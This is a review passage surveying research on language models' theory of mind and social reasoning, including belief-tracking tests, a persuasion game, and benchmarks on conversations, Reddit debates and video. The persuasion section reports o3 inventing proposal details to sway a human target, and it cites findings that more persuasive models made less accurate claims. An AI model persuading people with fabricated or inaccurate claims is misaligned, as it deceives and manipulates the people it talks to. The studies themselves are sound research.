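Here p₀ is the probability that the answer matches her first belief, p₁ is the probability that it matches the present facts, and w is the probability that she noticed the change. If w is near 1, the answer depends mostly on the present facts, and if it is near 0, mostly on her first belief. With such programs, Kev-4B's score on belief pairs rose from 26% to 79%, above Kimi K3's own 70%. Kev-4B could evidently answer many of the smaller questions but didn't reliably combine the answers by itself.

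### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has simpler facts but questions that go further. A typical story is two sentences long and is followed by three questions. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No |
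| Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay |
| Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

The test has 1,147 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, such as buying second-hand goods or carrying a closed bag. The researchers avoided words like "sees" and "notices", so the reader has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a Pringles can. Language models wrote the stories, and three people had to approve every part of each one. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

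| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but Gu and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5. Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's o1 did much worse than the earlier o1-preview at predicting behaviour, and GPT-5 scored 64.4%, the same as Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024.

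These gaps are large enough to prove that a subject contradicted itself, which separate averages often can't do. GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5% of stories and about behaviour in 64.4%, so in at least 34% of stories it recognised that the character didn't know something but still predicted that they would act as if they did. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgement, far below guessing, so it must have been systematically judging characters by facts they couldn't have known.

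The judgement question can be read another way, since buying mouldy chips is arguably a bad choice in hindsight. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and no model scored above 30% on any of them. When they tested people on 50 of the stories, accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than it did for the models. The behaviour question is harder to dismiss as ambiguous, because Mary can't report mould she doesn't know about.

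A more serious problem is that the right answer to the awareness question is "no" in every story, as it was in the faux pas test on which LLaMA2-70B did so well. The near-perfect scores may therefore overstate how well models infer what people know. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored only 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better, but a tendency to answer "no" would explain its score. That tendency would help only with the awareness question, so it could account for some of the gap between awareness and behaviour. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mould would test this.

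Reminders give better evidence that the stronger models had useful knowledge but failed to apply it. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the next question, the model's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement questions. With the same kind of reminder, GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgement.

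Telling models to think step by step helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the character knew. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, although the neighbour couldn't have known about the snake. Telling models to think about what each person is aware of worked much better. Combined with the reminder, this instruction brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average to 97.1%.

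### Newer results on SimpleToM

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models in October 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness questions and 28.9% on behaviour questions. Its overall average was 51.5%, which on its own would look like guessing. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B got only 3.1% of the judgement questions right.

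These scores depend heavily on the testing method. Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama 3.1 8B and reported 54.6% on judgement, compared with the 26.2% reported by Saxena and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, which may explain some of the difference. A gap between two questions is therefore more convincing when it appears under several methods, as the gap between awareness and behaviour does for this model.

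Saxena and colleagues also tried to find out whether models are unable to apply what they infer or are able to but don't. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it an answered question from the same group of stories raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The researchers note that, given such gains, ordinary testing understates what a model can do with help. The gains don't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, since an answered example also supplies information.

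Nobody appears to have published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap persists in them. A model that scores poorly at predicting behaviour also may not perform poorly when it has to act, since GPT-5 outperformed people at arranging what others believe in the game designed by Slater and colleagues.

### Whether the answers fit one account of a mind

SimpleToM tests reasoning in one direction, from what a person knows to what they will do. People also reason in the other direction, inferring what someone believes or wants from what they did. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model's answers in the two directions were consistent with each other.

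One study used a scene in which a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents. Its predictions came closest to those of a set of rules that combine beliefs, preferences and effort as a person would. But the test was easy, because those rules predict that he will open the nearby box 85% of the time.

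Muchovej and colleagues then turned the scene into a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and romance and action replace apples and oranges. The two scenes have the same logical structure, so the researchers expected closely matching predictions. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred the character's beliefs from their actions, but 0.18 when it inferred their preferences.

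These low correlations don't necessarily show a lack of general understanding. A sensible person might expect Jason to take 50 steps for an apple but not to wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance, since a long wait may put someone off more than a walk across a room. Because most predictions favour the nearby box, the correlation may also depend heavily on the few cases where the character might choose differently.

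A check within a single scene avoids the first of these problems. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and a model makes the predictions in the middle column below, which are invented for illustration. If all three preferences were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after Jason walks to the basket by dividing its prediction by the sum of all three, which is 120%.

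| What Jason likes | Predicted chance that he goes to the basket | Implied probability after he goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 90% | 75% |
| Both fruits | 30% | 25% |
| Only oranges | 0% | 0% |

If asked directly, a model that predicts this way should answer that Jason probably likes only apples. If it answers that he likes only oranges, its prediction and its answer can't come from the same account of how preferences lead to actions. Neither has to match what a person would say, so a model can pass this check with a theory of mind that is consistent but unlike ours.

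GPT-4o's direct answers fell well short of matching the implied ones in both scenes. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check that doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. They gave GPT-4o the beliefs or preferences it had inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict the same action. GPT-4o fell short here too, scoring below the near-perfect level they expected. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but this is too strong, since an imperfect match is compatible with a partial connection. The study has no human benchmark, so it doesn't show how close people would come to a perfect score.

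The researchers tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. An earlier report of the work, *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2025), had a broader title, and they still expect other models to behave similarly. The coloured-container experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* gives some reason to doubt this. In that experiment, GPT-4o was sometimes completely right and sometimes chose whichever container stood where the correct one had been, while GPT-5 was right almost every time. The experiment tested only predictions from beliefs, so GPT-5 might still fail to reason consistently in the other direction. The lenient check would be a good way to find out because it needs no answer key. Giving it to people as well would show whether a near-perfect score is a fair standard.

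## Persuasion when the other person's views are given or must be discovered

Most of the tests described so far give the model everything it needs in the text, but in conversation people often have to ask. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations using a persuasion game called MindGames. OpenAI's o1-preview easily outperformed people when the game displayed the other player's knowledge and preferences, but people did better when they had to find these out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Yet o3 persuaded real people at least as often as human persuaders did.

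### The rules of MindGames

A persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target knows only five.

The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It scores each proposal using only the facts it knows, adding a point for every effect it wants and subtracting one for every effect it doesn't want. It chooses the proposal with the highest score and keeps its earlier choice if there is a tie.

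The persuader has eight messages to reveal facts and ask questions, and can't reveal false information. Revealing two of the missing facts is enough to persuade the target, but revealing everything makes the target choose a different proposal.

In the table below, the persuader wants the target to choose A. The target likes public trust, dislikes development speed and doesn't care about safety. The missing facts come from an example by Moore and colleagues, and the other entries are invented to complete it.

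| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decreases | Decreases (missing) | No effect |
| B | No effect | Decreases (missing) | Increases (missing) |
| C | Increases | Increases (missing) | Increases |

The target's choice depends on which of the missing facts it learns.

| What the persuader reveals | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
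| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A decreases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| C increases speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader who can't see the target's views should first ask which attributes the target likes and what it knows about each proposal. The answers would show that speed counts against C and in favour of A, and that the target doesn't know about either effect. The persuader should then reveal those two facts and say nothing about B.

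The target is a computer program that answers questions about its views truthfully but never volunteers anything. In a game about education policy, one person won by first asking the target which proposal it was choosing and what it liked and disliked. The target was choosing C and disliked all three attributes. After an unsuccessful attempt involving student achievement, the persuader pointed out that C would increase economic competitiveness and A would decrease it, and the target switched to A. The persuader never asked what the target already knew, so finding the right two facts took some luck.

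### The reversal

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's preferences and what the target knows, so a single message can win the game. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them. Moore and colleagues recruited 124 Americans through Prolific, who played 199 revealed and 202 hidden games and earned an extra dollar for each win. o1-preview also played about 200 games in each condition.

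| Persuader | Views revealed | Views hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |

In the hidden condition, people won 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview (p = 0.006), and the 18% figure is derived from this difference. The study reports a difference of 68 points between o1-preview's two conditions, but its test results are consistent with a difference of about 60.

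Random disclosure would win much less than a third of the time. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the probability of avoiding the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the probability that the remaining choices include both helpful facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n is 6. The researchers used a slightly stricter baseline of 10%, which people clearly beat and o1-preview did not (p = 0.133).

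This is still a low bar, because a persuader in the example above could win without knowing what the target likes, by revealing everything about A and C and nothing about B. People's 29% alone therefore doesn't prove that they worked out the target's preferences.

People's 22% win rate in the revealed condition is surprisingly low, since the screen showed them all the information they needed. Some participants never won a game, while others won every game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. A player may also have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. Unlike the participants in Slater and colleagues' experiment, these participants didn't have to pass practice tasks first. Some of o1-preview's 56-point lead may therefore be due to people's difficulty following the rules.

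People did no better with the target's views on the screen than without them (p = 0.071). This comparison is less reliable because an error forced the researchers to rerun the games that showed these views, so they took place later than the games that didn't.

### Why the models failed to find out

People asked about all of the target's knowledge and preferences in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. When the target's views were hidden, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while o1-preview gained little from more messages.

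A failure to ask about the other person's views could explain nearly all of o1-preview's drop. Suppose it asked for everything it needed in 15% of the games where the views were hidden, and won 78% of those, the same rate as when the views were shown. If it won 7.5% of the other hidden-view games by luck, its overall success rate when views were hidden would be 18%.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they presented the hidden game to the models, with 20 games for each version. o1-preview won 60% of games after seeing an example of a perfect game. When it had to choose from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures, it won 80%, about as often as in the revealed condition. A hint to consider asking questions did not improve its success.

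The menu prompted questions, but it also removed a source of error, which may account for some of the improvement. In the ordinary game, GPT-4o identifies for the program the facts revealed and the questions asked in each message. In a later check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater found a disclosure.

Models without reasoning training, by contrast, apparently couldn't work out which facts to reveal even when they had the answers. GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20% of revealed games, and asking more questions in the new versions of the game didn't help them.

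### Replacing the program with people

The follow-up tested only one model, o3. In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues had o3 play against the same kind of program and compared its results with those of the original 124 people. In the second, people took the program's role as targets, with preferences the researchers assigned them. In the third, the targets used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The second experiment had 152 participants and the third had 79, including both persuaders and targets.

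| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Revealed | 22% of 199 games | 65% of about 200 |
| Program | Hidden | 29% of 202 | 6% of about 200 |
| Person with assigned preferences | Revealed | 35% of 62 | 66% of 35 |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% of 44 | 51% of 43 |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 54% of 48 | 94% of 18 |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 37% of 57 | 43% of 23 |

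Against the program, o3 did even worse than o1-preview in the hidden condition. It did ask questions, averaging 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people, but it also revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people. In one game, it spent three messages saying that a proposal would increase development speed and public trust before it asked what the target thought of them. The target disliked both. Asking so late helps little, because persuaders in this game can't take back a fact they have revealed.

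o3 significantly outperformed people at persuading human targets only when the targets' views were revealed. In the abstract of the first version, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (February 2026) reported that language models outperformed people "across all conditions" with human targets, but they dropped that claim from the revised version.

The human-target results also depend on which games are included. The researchers excluded 406 of the 736 completed games because the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not match the target's own preferences. When these games are included, o3's lead is also significant in the hidden condition of the third experiment, even after correction for multiple tests. When they are excluded, its lead in that experiment's revealed condition narrowly misses significance after the same correction (p = 0.051). It is fairly safe to conclude that o3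 was at least as persuasive as the human participants, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Persuading someone without working out their views

Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target, to see whether persuaders had won by revealing the right facts. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Most of the successful persuasion, by both people and o3, therefore did not come from revealing the two facts that would have changed the program's choice.

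One likely reason is that people are more cooperative than the program and may mention what they want without being asked, which would help a persuader who asks few questions. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions on average. But this can't be the full explanation, because a persuader who used such remarks to choose the right facts would have persuaded the program too.

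People also handled ties differently from the program, which always keeps its earlier choice. A person may agree to the persuader's proposal if it seems just as good. In 20% of games in the second experiment, the person's choice differed from the one the program would have made but was equally good, judged by the target's assigned preferences and the facts revealed. In another 19%, the person's choice was better when judged by all nine facts. Targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so o3's success doesn't seem to have depended on leading them into bad decisions.

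Rhetoric and invented details may have helped as well. In the third experiment, a human target asked o3 how an ocean energy proposal would strengthen marine ecosystems. o3 described light moorings, slow turbines and a fund for restoring kelp and coral, none of which was among the game's facts. The target eventually chose that proposal. Details that o3 invented for the program, such as the exact size of a proposal's effect on safety, made no difference.

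A much larger study suggests that models can be persuasive without tailoring their arguments to the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Giving a model information about its listener increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing it to provide facts and evidence worked better, shifting opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

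These models could still respond to what people told them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written. Background information about a listener may add little, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't rule out that paying attention to the listener's replies helps.

### A new context or a harder task

MindGames changes only the context when it sets the same kind of puzzle in five cover stories, which range from Moon settlements to school lunches. Hiding the target's views makes the task itself more demanding, because even a consistent player must then decide what to ask, remember the answers and know when to stop asking. A fall from 78% to 18% when the views are hidden is therefore not in itself evidence of poor robustness.

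Moore and colleagues acknowledge the extra step but argue that people handle it well and models don't, which suggests that people and models reason about others differently. The human scores support this only weakly. If people struggled with the rules or with choosing facts, those problems would have limited their scores in both conditions, and the extra step might have made little difference. People also asked about all the target's views in about 40% of revealed games, although the answers were on the screen, so many may have played both versions in much the same way.

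Models also have trouble finding missing information in tasks that don't require reasoning about another person. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. The models, including o1-preview, picked the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems, and often failed to do so even on problems they could solve when given all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 39% when the details of a task arrived over several messages, partly because models made assumptions early and didn't recover.

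The problem persists in some newer models. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and others on problems with up to four missing facts. The models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too soon. They solved the logic problems correctly once the researchers supplied the missing facts. The failures in MindGames may therefore come from a general weakness at seeking information.

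The cover stories are a better but limited test of robustness. Moore and colleagues report the same overall pattern in all five, with o1-preview doing poorly in every hidden version. However, each story had only about 40 games per condition, so chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about six percentage points. A simple test would show that o1-preview's 18% success rate over 200 games was clearly above the 10% baseline. The researchers' test, which allows for differences between stories, did not show this, possibly because o1-preview's success varied considerably from story to story.

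The menu result is also closer to a robustness test than the main comparison. In both versions, the target's views were hidden and the same facts would persuade the target, but o1-preview's success rose from about 20% to 80% when the form of its messages changed. It isn't a pure test, because the menu also showed the model what it could ask, and no people played that version.

This distinction matters when comparing MindGames with the finding that GPT-5 was less robust than people at planning beliefs without conversation. In the game behind that finding, the player can work out from the start what every character has seen, much as in the revealed condition of MindGames. Slater and colleagues changed that game's setting, while Moore and colleagues changed what the player had to do. A model could be equally good in hotels and hospitals and still fail to ask questions in both, so the two results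 shouldn't count as evidence of a single robustness gap.

Moore and colleagues wrote a version of the hidden game in which the persuader seeks approval for laboratory experiments from an automated screening system, but they gave it only to models. Having people play it too could show whether models have trouble reasoning about other minds or trouble finding things out. If people did no better than models, the gap in the original game would seem to be specific to reasoning about others. If people still did better, it would probably be because they are better at asking for what they need to know.

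## Whether results carry over to other social settings

Most of the tests so far measure how well models track who knows or believes what. A model that does well on them may still do worse than people at other social tasks, such as replying to an awkward message or guessing what will change someone's mind. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 cover tasks like these. How models compared with people varied by task, but not in a consistent direction. In one study, models did better than a person at analysing conversations and worse at replying to them, while another study found nearly the reverse.

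Four of the six studies report human scores, all from very small groups. None of the studies kept difficulty equal across its settings. A model's uneven scores therefore don't by themselves show a lack of robustness. The same is true of o1-preview's lower scores in MindGames when it had to find out the other player's views.

### Analysing a conversation and replying to it

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) contains 2,221 real conversations between pairs of people on a Chinese social networking app. Each ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a hint, a refusal or a question about how sincere the user is. The model must reply on the user's behalf in at most 15 characters.

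The researchers tested eight models on 312 of these conversations, in two ways. In one, the model replied straight away. In the other, before replying, it described the other person's motive, the reason for it and their emotional attitude, and then its own aim and strategy. Three graduate students scored each part 0, 5 or 10. The human baseline is one graduate student with a background in psychology, who did the same tasks as the models.

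| Score out of 10 | Human expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4o | Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other person's motive | 5.68 | 8.04 | 7.62 | 5.63 | 2.63 |
| Reason for the motive | 5.41 | 8.01 | 7.57 | 5.72 | 2.63 |
| Other person's emotional attitude | 6.99 | 9.06 | 8.95 | 7.65 | 4.61 |
| Own aim | 7.68 | 8.22 | 7.47 | 7.03 | 6.51 |
| Own strategy | 7.11 | 6.99 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 6.25 |
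| Reply after analysis | 6.13 | 5.73 | 5.32 | 5.07 | 4.63 |
| Direct reply | 6.40 | 5.94 | 5.28 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the expert by more than two points on each of the three questions about the other person. Its lead shrank or disappeared on the questions about its own response, and the expert wrote better replies than any of the models. Models that explained a message well did not reliably answer it well. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, a Chinese model, was by far the worst at explaining motives, yet its direct replies scored higher than GPT-4o's.

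The scoring may account for some of this pattern, because it favoured thorough analyses and socially bold replies. An analysis that was correct but superficial got 5, and a 10 required deeper insight, such as an unspoken motive or a link between several parts of the conversation. The models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the expert, who tended to give a first impression. A polite and adequate reply got 5, and a 10 required taking control of the conversation. The other person never confirmed what they had meant and never received the new replies, so all the scores depend on the three students' judgement.

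In direct replies, the expert outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.46 points. If scores for single replies have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the standard error of that difference is about 0.24, so the lead is borderline statistically significant. A different expert might also have scored higher or lower, and Huang, Zhao and Gao acknowledge that one person's scores may understate what experts can do.

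The researchers also report that models gave worse replies when they analysed the conversation first. In blind comparisons, the students preferred the direct reply, written without that analysis, for all eight models. In one case, a model wrote in its analysis that the topic should shift, and its reply then changed the subject abruptly. Its direct reply gently turned a negotiation about a phone call into light conversation. The researchers call this a gap between thought and action.

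However, the students also preferred the expert's direct reply in about 57% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the format, which they say forced the expert to reason unnaturally, but it could have hindered the models too. Analysing the conversation first also did not harm every model, since GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 2.5 Max had slightly higher average scores when they did so.

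Of the 12 types of conversation, models' analyses scored lowest on euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness, where the meaning is indirect. Models did better when the other person issued an open challenge, for example by asking the user to prove their worth. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on the surface meaning of words, but they discuss this pattern only for models, and an indirect message gives any reader less evidence of what the other person means. If the expert's scores fell just as far on the same messages, the models would be no less robust than the expert.

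### Choosing a persuasive reply and predicting the reaction

In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) selected 200 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Each thread included one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't.

In the behavioural task, a model reads the original post and both replies and must pick the reply that worked. In the cognitive task, it reads the post and one of the replies and must predict the poster's reaction by choosing among four descriptions of what the poster will believe, feel or intend in their next message. The model can't see that message, but Gemini 2.5 Pro read it before writing the descriptions.

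| Subject | Behavioural | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 65.0% | 85.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Person B | 40.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Person C | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Average of the three people | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 76.0% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

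In the study, the best model did slightly better than the best person on the behavioural task, while the best person did better on belief, emotion and intent. But the study tested only three people, all computer science students. Each person answered 20 behavioural questions and 40 each on belief, emotion and intent, while the models answered 200 behavioural questions and 400 on each of the other three.

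Person C answered 15 of 20 questions correctly, or 75%. One more correct answer would have raised C's score to 80%, higher than every model's. With so few questions, C's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so Qwen's one-point lead doesn't show that it is more accurate than C.

The "best person" is C on the behavioural task and A on the other three measures. Taking the highest of three scores also favours people. If three people each had a true success rate of 80%, the best of them would score about 85% on 40 questions through luck alone. Sonnet 4.6 trails the best person by 2 to 6 points on the cognitive measures, which is about as much as this effect could produce. It scores 13 points above the three people's average on belief, 8 above on intent and 1 below on emotion. Three people are too few to establish whether models are better or worse than people at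 any of these tasks.

Always choosing the longer reply is right 65.5% of the time, which beats the three people's average and four of the 15 model results. Length doesn't fully explain Qwen's score, though. Removing 33 threads in which the successful reply was far longer lowered Qwen's score from 76.0% to 71.3%. The length rule's score would have fallen further, to about 59%.

Emotion was the hardest measure for every model, perhaps partly because some of the questions have no clear answer. Even when the three people could read the poster's next message, any two of them chose the same emotion only 70–75% of the time.

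The four scores aren't directly comparable either, because guessing is right half the time on the behavioural task and a quarter of the time on the others. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the largest possible improvement over guessing:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Sonnet 4.6's 71.5% on the behavioural task becomes 43%, and its 59.0% on emotion becomes 45%, so it no longer appears weaker at emotion than at choosing replies.

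The PERSO results conflict less with those of SI-Bench than they seem to. In PERSO's behavioural task, a model has to recognise a good reply, whereas in SI-Bench it has to write one. A model could be good at recognising such replies but bad at writing them.

### Seven kinds of question about one story

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices change the story. It includes questions about what would have happened if a character had acted differently, and the answers can be checked against the game's other branches. In one scene, a negotiator can agree or refuse to send away a police helicopter. When asked what a refusal would lead to, GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from the rotors, but in the game, the helicopter's presence puts more psychological pressure on the person he is negotiating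 with.

The test has 532 questions with six options each. The researchers replaced character and place names to make it harder for models to draw on the many online guides to the game.

| Kind of question | Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 74 | 93% | 84% | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Next action | 78 | 88% | 67% | 63% | 74% | 72% |
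| Emotions | 120 | 91% | 70% | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Changes in relationships | 94 | 89% | 83% | 73% | 55% | 52% |
| Moral dilemmas | 21 | 86% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 33% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 50 | 88% | 62% | 46% | 50% | 56% |
| Causes of an outcome | 95 | 86% | 71% | 64% | 56% | 59% |

People scored between 86% and 93% on every kind of question, while GPT-4o ranged from 29% to 85%. The lowest model scores are mostly on moral dilemmas, which have only 21 questions and where the answer counted as right is the one most players of the game chose. Without the moral dilemmas, GPT-4o's scores still span 35 points, compared with 7 for people.

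This is better evidence of a difference in consistency than either previous study offers. People found the seven kinds of question about equally difficult, which is a reasonable substitute for the researchers having designed them that way. People's scores on the seven kinds differ no more than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Pro's scores differ more, and chance would produce differences that large only about 2% of the time.

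The contrast with people is weaker for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, than for the others. Huang, Shi and colleagues compared accuracy on questions about intentions, actions and emotions with accuracy on questions about causes and alternative outcomes. People's accuracy fell from 90.8% on the first group to 86.9% on the second, which could be chance, while six of the eight models did significantly worse on the second group. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 78% to 54%. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly less accurate than people, but it fell only from 73% to 68%, not much more than they did. The other model without a significant drop, ARC-Hunyuan-Video, did badly on everything. The researchers built the questions with other Gemini models, which might have given Gemini 3 Pro an advantage.

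The models also didn't all receive the same information. People and the Gemini models had the full video with sound, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 32 silent still images, or about one every 2.7 seconds for a typical clip. The game shows brief on-screen messages for some changes in relationships, and the stills could easily miss them. This may be one reason both models did so much worse than Gemini 3 Pro on relationships. It can't be the only reason for low scores on relationships, because Qwen3-Omni had the full video and scored 33%.

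Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy also fell by about 6% without sound, with the largest losses on causes and emotions. A model that can't process audio will therefore have more uneven scores, even if it reasons about people equally well in every case.

The human baseline comes from five of the study's authors, one of whom had played the game. None answered a question whose answer they had already checked, but they knew what kind of test it was. Only one person's answer counted for each question. On 50 questions that all five answered, individual scores ranged from 80% to 96%.

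### Playing with a partner and against an opponent

The remaining tests are interactive. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game about secret codes. Two partners know four numbered words, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". One of them receives a code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the word each digit refers to, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other partner and an opponent who doesn't know the words both try to guess the code. Everyone sees the code after each turn, so the opponent gradually learns what the hints for each digit have in common. The best hints are therefore clear to the partner but obscure to the opponent.

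In the study's human baseline, pairs of people played ten games against a model and won four. The researchers then replayed the games with the same human hints but a model as the guesser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 17% of the time, and no other model won more than 7%. The replays put the models at a disadvantage because the people giving the hints had been responding to their human partners' guesses.

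Models also ranked differently depending on their partner. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest model when models played with each other but did worse than GPT-4o when a person gave the hints. Ten games are too few to say much about why. The game's difficulty also depends on the partner and the opponent.

The game also includes theory-of-mind tests. In one, the opponent guesses the four words, learns what they are, and then says what it had believed or what another opponent would believe. In an easy version, any answer except the real words counts as correct. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, did slightly better on it than the newer reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. On a strict version, which requires the same words as the original guess, no model scored above 10%.

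In another test, the player giving the hints predicts the opponent's guess. Every model except Llama predicted that the opponent would find the code on nearly every turn, though the opponent did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when the opponent has no hints yet and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Llama was worse at predicting the exact guess, but that comparison is misleading because a player who always predicts the correct code will be right about 52% of the time without considering what the opponent knows.

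A summary for the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares these failures to those of children under five. The games with human players didn't include these tests, so the comparison relies on earlier studies that tested children with different materials.

### Running a household

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as controllers of a simulated household robot. The test has 750 scored episodes in six "editions", each covering a week in a home. In one kind of episode, one resident throws away a rotten apple while another is out. When the second resident asks for the apple, the robot should explain that it's gone. The study compares models with each other and has no human baseline.

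| Edition | Episodes | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older married couple | 150 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Engaged couple | 150 | 81.3% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 82.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
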